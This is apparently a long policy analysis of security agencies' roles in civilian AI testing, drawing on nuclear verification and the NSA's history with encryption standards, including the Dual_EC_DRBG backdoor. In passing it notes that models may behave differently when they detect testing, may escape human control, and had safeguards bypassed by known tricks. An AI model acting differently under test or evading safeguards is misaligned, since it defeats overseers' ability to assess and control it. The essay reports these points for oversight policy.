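Warheads are a closer comparison to AI than missiles are, and they were also difficult to verify. In 1989 Soviet and American scientists tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile. The best detector, on a helicopter, picked up neutrons from the warhead's plutonium from 70 metres away. According to Cochran, it could show that warheads were on board but not necessarily how many. Much of nuclear verification therefore concentrates on the reactors and factories that make the material for warheads. The equivalent for AI would be the data centres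 and specialised chips needed to train frontier models, and most proposals for verifying limits on AI start there.

But a count of chips has the same weakness as the missile forecasts of 1958. It shows what a rival could build with maximum effort, so an intelligence agency that expects the worst may report a gap that doesn't exist.

Ownership also differs. The two governments in the 1988 experiment owned the bombs and test sites and could order their scientists to take part. Frontier AI models belong to companies, so an American president who promised China access to one would have to persuade or compel its developer to provide it. These companies have secrets to keep from each other as well as from foreigners. The weapons laboratories also understood nuclear bombs better than anyone else did, whereas military and intelligence agencies know more than AI companies only about specific threats.

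On the other hand, private ownership makes first contact easier. Yang took years to introduce American and Chinese weapons scientists to each other, while AI researchers from both countries already read each other's papers and go to the same conferences. The NRDC's project also suggests that outsiders can start work that governments later take over. But the project needed both governments' cooperation, and the Soviet government wanted it to succeed.

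The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be in measurement. The Americans and Soviets argued for years about yields, but they agreed on what a kiloton was and on a 150-kiloton limit. Their disagreement was largely about the numbers in a formula, which an experiment could help settle. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is. A model's score on an evaluation depends on how the testers phrase their questions, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

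Governments can agree on a numerical threshold for the computing used in training, as the EU has with its 10²⁵ operations, but this measures effort and is a poor guide to what the model can do. The 1988 experiment, which compared measuring methods without changing the limit itself, offers a modest idea that could carry over to AI. American and Chinese testers could run their evaluations on the same model, perhaps one that anyone can already download, and find out where their results differ. Neither side would have to show the other anything secret.

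Finally, both nuclear powers feared an accidental or unauthorised launch, and a lock reduced that danger without making the weapon more powerful. American and Chinese officials may share some fears about AI, such as terrorists using it to make weapons or an AI system escaping human control. But they have more reason to worry about sharing the remedies than the nuclear powers had with locks, because many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. For instance, training a model on human judgements of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful ones, but also makes it better at following instructions, including those from an army.

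For this reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and talk about risk management and incident reporting instead. In Ding's terms, one country can explain these subjects to another in words. But if his theory is right, the harder safety problems will need scientists who have worked together for years, and RAND also notes that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation on locks possible. Keeping to safe subjects protects American technology now, but it may leave the two countries where the weapons laboratories were in 1999, with the most important subjects not yet addressed and too little trust for cooperation to survive a scandal.

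## Cryptography: an intelligence agency inside civilian standards

For about fifty years, the NSA has advised the American civilians who set encryption standards, far longer than any security agency has worked on AI safety. Its role has mostly been to supply knowledge. In the 1970s it helped make one standard stronger and wouldn't say how. About thirty years later it almost certainly planted a weakness in another. In both cases, outsiders at the time saw much the same thing, a set of numbers that nobody would explain.

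An encryption standard is a published method for scrambling data. Because the method is public, the protection comes from a key, a secret number that the computer uses to scramble the data. Two computers can communicate privately only if they use the same method, so a few standards protect most of the world's banking, messaging and software updates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that also houses the AI testing centre CAISI, sets the US standards. Federal agencies must follow them for unclassified data, and companies around the world adopt them.

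The NSA's two jobs conflict here. Protecting American networks requires strong standards, but spying on foreigners who use the same products is easier with weak ones. The ideal standard for an eavesdropper has a weakness that only the eavesdropper can exploit. American officials call this idea "nobody but us".

### Stronger tables and a shorter key

In 1973 NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked for proposals for a cipher that civilians could use. The bureau had little cryptographic expertise of its own, so it relied on the NSA to judge them. IBM's proposal became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

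DES contains eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits (ones and zeros) with four. The rest of the cipher is simple shuffling and adding, which an attacker could undo with algebra, so the cipher's strength depends on the tables. IBM and the NSA kept secret their reasons for choosing these tables, and critics suspected a trapdoor.

Accounts differ on who chose the tables. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, insisted that the NSA had dictated nothing. His colleague Alan Konheim recalled sending the tables to Washington and getting different ones back. The NSA's declassified history describes the agency working with IBM to strengthen the tables.

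The reason for the design of the DES tables became public in the 1990s. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted results. If some differences appear more often than chance allows, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. DES resisted this attack unusually well, while versions with randomly filled tables were far easier to break. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

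The key length reflects less well on the NSA. According to the agency's own history, IBM wanted a key of 64 bits, the NSA pressed for 48, and they settled on 56. Every bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine, costing about $20 million, that would test a trillion keys a second. It would need at most 20 hours to try every 56-bit key, compared with about seven months for 64 bits and less than five minutes for 48.

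The NSA was one of the few organisations that could afford such a machine in 1977. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. So the NSA had protected civilians from a clever attack while weakening their protection against an expensive one. A Senate committee investigated in 1978 and found that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key but had not tampered with the design.

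### A random-number generator with unexplained constants

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was about a thousand times slower than the others.

It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, which a computer can do quickly even for enormous numbers. Finding the number from the starting point and the result should take longer than anyone could wait. The same one-way step protects most connections to websites.

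The standard fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s and does two things with it:

- It computes s × Q and releases most of the digits of the result as random output.
- It computes s × P and takes its next secret number from the result.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person sees some output and works out the point s × Q, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying this point by d gives

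d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

which reveals the generator's next secret number, and so everything it will produce from then on. Computers often send some random numbers in the open and use later ones as keys, so an eavesdropper could predict the keys. Everybody else would have to find d by going backwards on the curve, which is what ought to be impossible.

Anyone can easily create a pair of points with a known d by making one from the other, but a designer can also easily avoid suspicion by deriving the points from a public formula, so that nobody could have picked them. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A contractor working on the standard replied that they could have generated it openly, but "NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he wasn't allowed to discuss it in public.

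Outsiders noticed the trick early. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom described it in a 2005 patent application, and Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented it at a large cryptography conference in August 2007. Shumow and Ferguson could prove that a secret d had to exist, but not that anyone had it. NIST kept the generator in its standard for six more years. Users could choose their own points, but companies seeking government certification for a product had to use the published ones.

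In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The documents described a $250-million-a-year programme whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. The New York Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never disclosed the origin of the points, so the case is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for refusing to generate them in the open.

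The weakness didn't remain one that "nobody but us" could exploit, either. The network equipment maker Juniper used the generator with its own version of the point Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that point in Juniper's code with another, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper found the change in 2015. Bloomberg later attributed it to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

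### What NIST changed

NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the 2013 reports and later removed it from the standard. It also asked an outside panel to review its procedures. The panel, which included the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reported in 2014 that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA. American law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the panel thought it should continue to, but with enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary.

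In 2016 NIST adopted written rules for developing cryptographic standards, which committed it to publishing drafts for comment, acknowledging the NSA's contributions and using open competitions where it could. The rules make it harder to get unexplained advice into a standard, and they give NIST's staff a reason to refuse when they are told not to ask for an explanation, though an agency can still give dishonest advice.

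Trust returned more slowly abroad. In 2013 the NSA published two new ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and asked the International Organization for Standardization to adopt them. Delegates from several American allies objected, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG, and the organisation dropped both ciphers in 2018, although nobody had found a serious flaw in either. Opponents of the agencies' involvement would predict this outcome. The distrust also harmed the NSA's defensive work, because even designs it had made in good faith now looked suspect.

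### Choosing the post-quantum standards in public

Before the scandal, NIST had run a successful competition to replace DES. Starting in 1997, it invited proposals from around the world, published all 15 candidates and let their designers attack each other's work. Two Belgians designed the winner, which the NSA later approved for top-secret information.

The next big replacement was in public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a key without having communicated before. The older method, RSA, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it advised those who hadn't moved not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for algorithms that could resist attack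 by a quantum computer, which, if large enough, would break both RSA and elliptic curves.

The sudden change started rumours. The NSA had also dropped P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, from its list of algorithms for protecting government secrets, while keeping a larger one. In a 2015 paper, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes went through the possible explanations, including that the NSA could already break the curves.

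NIST called for proposals for a replacement in 2016 instead of asking the NSA for one. It accepted 69 and spent several years inviting attacks on them. In early 2022 a researcher at IBM broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, which had survived three rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in 2024. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

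The NSA advised throughout, and NIST says it made the decisions itself. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein doubted that NIST was being open about the NSA's influence, and sued NIST for its records in 2022. He also accused NIST of overstating the strength of one version of ML-KEM, which NIST denied. Others could follow that argument because the design and NIST's reasoning were public, whereas with DES people could argue only about motives.

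The NSA also relies on these standards, requiring the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for networks that carry American secrets. If it planted a weakness in the standards and a rival found it, the weakness would expose those networks too, although the agency might still think it could keep the weakness secret.

### The disclosures of December 2026

By late 2026 knowledge was also flowing the other way, from civilians to the agency. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public learned of this over one confusing week:

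| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography because of separate, secret discoveries by AI companies; eight technology companies support it |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms the secret discoveries; NIST backs its post-quantum standards |
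| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the discoveries |

The secret discoveries are a bigger problem than the published attack because they concern algorithms people are using now. Bellovin estimated that using the published attack would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA warned operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so a government with secrets to keep for 75 years has to hurry even if nobody can decrypt its messages yet. Most people have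 few such secrets. Still, bitcoin plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that an American official said people didn't have to hoard food.

The companies said they would move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Meanwhile the NSA's request that companies pause such research seems to be growing into something more permanent. Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report that appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said the NSA was considering three further measures:

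- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography;
- limits on what commercial users can do with AI models to find weaknesses;
- a "first look" for the NSA at any significant finding.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". One source said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. Some foreign cryptographers' own work might also be classified, so that they could no longer read it.

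The history counts against the first look more than against any other measure. Whoever sees an attack first can warn the public or exploit the weakness before anyone else knows about it. Supporters can argue that publishing an attack before people have switched would help criminals and foreign spies. That justifies delaying publication and limiting who is told, but NIST or an independent panel could be told first instead of an agency that breaks codes.

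### What outsiders can and cannot check

The official statements don't name an algorithm, so cryptographers have been reading the NSA's guidance for clues. The NSA tells operators to look for methods outside its approved lists, such as elliptic curves other than two large ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the instruction covers P-256 and the equally common Curve25519, but not RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would be urgent only if quantum computers had also made great progress, and nobody mentioned any.

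Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, found the same list less telling because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA, so those choices would appear with or without a new attack. That is a good reason not to read much into the list, but it doesn't explain the NSA's urgency. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier later added to a blog post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. Well-informed outsiders therefore disagree about which of the web's main encryption methods are at risk.

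| Official claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The new weaknesses are real | Nothing directly |
| They pose no immediate, widespread threat | Only that no attack has come to light |
| The post-quantum standards don't share them | The designs are public, so anyone can attack them, but not with the secret method |

Britain's confirmation adds a little support to the first claim. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber centre called the discovery new and valid. But the centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and it referred questions about who made it to the NSA. The centre belongs to GCHQ, so its second opinion comes from a close partner with the same conflict of interest.

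The companies could prove more without publishing the method. A sceptic could choose a public key and ask them for the secret number behind it, and anyone could check the answer instantly. If the attack still needs too much computing power at full size, they could run the test on a smaller curve. But this would show others which algorithm to attack.

Nobody outside the NSA can tell whether it already knew about the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, asks who found them first. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its list of recommended algorithms without explaining why, but kept a larger curve. An early discovery could explain dropping P-256, but a preference for larger keys could explain it equally well. Keeping the larger curve would be odd if the agency had known how to break elliptic curves in general.

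NIST is responsible for the civilian standards but may know less than the NSA. In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic". Soghoian points out that this phrase appears to refer to the published attack and not the secret discoveries. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and he wants NIST to speak for the government.

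Even so, people who distrust the NSA can follow its advice this time, because civilians chose the recommended designs in public and researchers everywhere have tried to break them for years. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the urgency because these designs are relatively new. Users can hedge by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to discourage such hybrids, which made some people suspicious, but now accepts them. The remaining risk is mostly practical. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could knock important systems offline.

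### What AI evaluation could copy

Three procedures made the NSA's help usable in the post-quantum case: NIST published its reasons, anyone could compete, and anyone could attack the candidates. Each has only a partial equivalent in AI evaluation.

Publishing reasons is the easiest safeguard. When a security agency asks civilian testers to add, change or drop a test, the testers can record the request and say publicly that they received it. If the reason is secret, they can insist that someone outside the agency hears it. Testers who have to keep their questions secret can publish a digital fingerprint of them in advance, so that anyone can later confirm that the released questions weren't changed. Such rules would have made it awkward to refuse to say where Q came from.

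Competitions are a poorer fit. The post-quantum competition took eight years, while developers release new leading models every few months. Published test questions also end up in training data, which ruins them as tests. A competition might still work for methods that change slowly, such as those for measuring whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon or for reporting the uncertainty in a score.

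Outsiders can already test a model by attacking it if anyone can download it. For other models, they need the developer's permission, and the developer may change the model the following week. Confirming that an attack succeeded is also harder than in cryptography. When the Belgian researchers broke SIKE, anyone could run their program and see the secret key come out. A layman can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, and most of the few people who can are employed by governments. Civilians therefore most need an agency's help in the areas where its judgement is hardest for them to check.

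Open scrutiny has limits even in cryptography, because critics need someone who is obliged to answer them. Shumow and Ferguson explained the danger of Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, but NIST did not act until a leak in 2013 prompted it to.

An agency that wanted to keep an AI capability for itself would also leave less evidence than the NSA did. Dual_EC_DRBG contained a strange constant that two people at Microsoft could examine. The equivalent in AI would be an agency steering testers away from a question, which would leave outsiders with nothing to examine because the test would never be written.

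## Government AI testing bodies and their ties to security agencies

Britain and the United States each have a civilian body that tests frontier models for the government. Security agencies supply both bodies with knowledge and, increasingly, test models themselves. The two countries began with almost the same arrangement in November 2023. By late 2026 the British body was still publishing its findings, but the American one had stopped. In the United States, the director of the NSA also had the power to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to need special attention.

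### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed, in the same month as the Bletchley summit. The institute grew out of a task force whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It belongs to the science ministry and at its founding had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. It depends on companies' goodwill for access, and several leading ones promised at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release.

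In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them test before release. Publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He presented the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government described protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime as founding principles of its approach to AI. The institute gained a team that studies criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Ministers told Parliament that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the "national security community".

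The new name changed the institute's work less than critics feared. It had already been testing whether models could help people make weapons or break into computers. The government did rule out work on freedom of speech. UKAuthority reported some controversy over signs that Britain was losing interest in safety, since it had just refused to sign the Paris summit's main statement. But the institute kept studying whether AI could escape human control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend.

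The institute's staff come from inside and outside the security agencies. Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 for caution in dealing with American security officials, became its chief technology officer. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became its interim director. The institute publishes research papers, a survey of trends across frontier models and the free software it uses to run tests, but withholds details that would help an attacker.

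It also gives intelligence agencies a way to access new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the institute. GCHQ could use that access to protect British networks or to break into foreign ones, so a company that agrees to a safety test has reason to ask who else will use its model.

### The American centre and its three names

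The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside NIST, a Commerce Department agency that doesn't regulate companies. A 2023 order from President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the department, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The institute's testing was always voluntary, beginning with agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024.

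In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. That September CAISI published a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This was a real safety finding, but the report also compared the models' performance and cost, which fits the opponents' prediction that official tests would measure how far the United States is ahead of China.

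The centre's position looked strong in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating companies to five. MeriTalk reported that the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that companies were supplying versions with weaker safeguards. Testers learn little about whether a model can plan a cyberattack if it refuses to try. The agreements also allowed tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), so testers can ask questions that are themselves secret.

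A month later, Trump's June order moved the most important decision to the director of the NSA, who decides when a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers are encouraged to show these models to the government before release. The order lists the officials the director should consult on this decision, and none are from NIST or the Commerce Department, though both have a say in the wider testing framework.

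Soon afterwards, the press reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while the government put the order into practice. The pause was still in force five months later, in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that published no research and had no permanent leader, although it had introduced a new director in May.

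By October the US AI testing agency had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) then reported that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A White House that wants good news about American AI could shape the center's findings without involving an intelligence agency.

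### The task force and the NSA

The American institute originally had a way to use the agencies' knowledge while keeping civilians in charge. In November 2024 it set up and chaired a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, each contributing expertise in its own field. The task force still existed in May 2026 and was to help with the new testing agreements. Trump's June order created a separate process for testing hacking ability and didn't mention the task force.

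General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. According to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*, its purpose was to understand threats to AI and to help the Pentagon's suppliers and the operators of national security systems use AI securely. This work was mostly protective, but in October 2024 President Biden also told the NSA to use the centre to develop rapid, classified tests of how well models could hack.

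By late 2026 the NSA was doing much more than advising. VandeHei reported that it was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). DiMolfetta (2026) noted the same day, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography.

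Outsiders can't easily judge the testing programme because its rules are secret too. The administration finished the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unreleased. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government. The White House's cyber office then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

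Participation is formally voluntary, and the June order explicitly doesn't authorise a licensing system. But within two weeks of signing it, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. Anthropic said the government cited unspecified national security concerns. PBS News reported that Amazon's chief executive had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model. Either way, companies deciding whether to volunteer for a test now know that the government may act against their products without one.

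### How secret nuclear knowledge became a filter

The project that Anthropic ran with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the clearest example of a security agency supplying knowledge to a civilian safety effort. It went through five steps:

1. In April 2024 NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later out of its successor. Anthropic supplied the models, which ran in a top secret computing environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in one before.
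2. The NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs, while the weapons knowledge behind the list stayed secret.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on more than 300 prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that these were artificial, to protect the privacy of real users.
4. NNSA experts checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly and helped Anthropic refine it.
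5. Anthropic began running the classifier on real conversations with Claude, and announced this in August 2025.

Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96 percent, which means the classifier missed about a dozen worrying prompts. The lack of false alarms is limited evidence that they are rare, because only about 80 of the prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of 80.

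The NNSA also wrote the criteria and graded the answers, so the result shows that the classifier learned to agree with the NNSA. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a real weapons programme whose members were trying to look like students. Outsiders can't check the list, the secret test results or which prompts the classifier missed, so they have to trust two organisations that both benefited from the project. Anthropic could show that it took nuclear risks seriously, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the partnership was also about finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

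Even so, the case supports the prediction that civilians would fix some dangers because an agency told them where to look. Anthropic couldn't have written the list alone, and the NNSA would have been reckless to publish all the information behind it. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

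### The White House Accord and a draft law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to check themselves. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, is not among them. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

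The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

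The companies agreed on these dates with the AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is one of his deputies on the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). An intelligence official therefore oversees the timetable for civilian safety promises, though his agencies don't carry out the audits.

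The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, so the main authority would be civilian. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. In early December 2026 it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could see how it trains a model and which warnings it ignores, which they could not learn from testing the finished product.

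The existing arrangements give the agencies quite different roles:

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What security agencies do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Science ministry | Supply knowledge and staff; gain access to models |
| CAISSI and the TRAINS task force | Commerce Department | Supply knowledge and help with tests |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic | Test the model, supply the criteria, check the results |
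| Testing under the June order | NSA with civilian departments | Test models and set the threshold |
| White House Accord | The companies | Supervise the timetable, through Clayton |

None of them gives civilians the job of testing the AI that the agencies themselves use.

### Expertise against openness

The main argument for giving the agencies a role is their skills. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that can hack, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack the best models and deal with an encryption crisis.

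If the security agencies have more expertise in AI testing than the government's civilian centre, CAISI, that is because the government kept the centre tiny. The Brennan Center blames the administration's "gutting of agencies" for weakening trust in its ability to oversee AI. Britain's civilian institute has managed to recruit people who can test frontier models. But recruitment can't give a civilian institute secret knowledge of how foreign spies work or how a warhead is built, so the case for relying on the security agencies' expertise is much stronger for those subjects than for testing in general. The agencies also add less access to models than it might seem, since five companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before the NSA took over.

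Critics worry that "security" leaves out harms that involve no enemy, such as benefits software that wrongly rejects claims. Kyle replied in a letter to the UK Parliament that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks, and that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of specialists, provided that somebody else examines the harms it leaves out. The American order is narrower because its threshold depends only on a model's ability to hack. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses wouldn't qualify. In practice, the leading models tend to be good at many things, so this gap is less dangerous than it sounds.

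The loss of published findings is harder to defend. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who wants the NSA involved, asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish where possible. His office argued in its letter that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

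Officials can reply that a detailed report on which model hacks best, and how, would help criminals choose a model and use it. But the centre could publish a score and keep the questions secret, much as the joint report of 2024 disclosed that Claude's safeguards had failed without including instructions for building a weapon. Opponents of the agencies predicted that findings would be public until an agency became involved, and the events in June fit that prediction. However, it isn't certain that the NSA asked for the silence, and the White House may have had its own reasons for wanting it.

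### China's counterparts

China has several civilian bodies that do parts of this work, but no single equivalent. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it abroad as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its leaders are academics and former officials, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The association is more a network than a laboratory, and its members do their own testing.

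The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds the legal power. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. It can therefore keep a product off the market, which neither the British institute nor CAISI can do. Much of the assessment concerns censorship. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

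China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, also runs a testing body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The centre examines commercial software and maintains a public database of flaws in it. In 2017 the American company Recorded Future found that the database was slower to list serious flaws that hackers could exploit, and suggested that the ministry was first considering them for its own operations. It is unclear from outside how much the centre tests frontier models. If American and Chinese testers ever compare results, each side will have grounds to suspect that the other's intelligence service is reading them.

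## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

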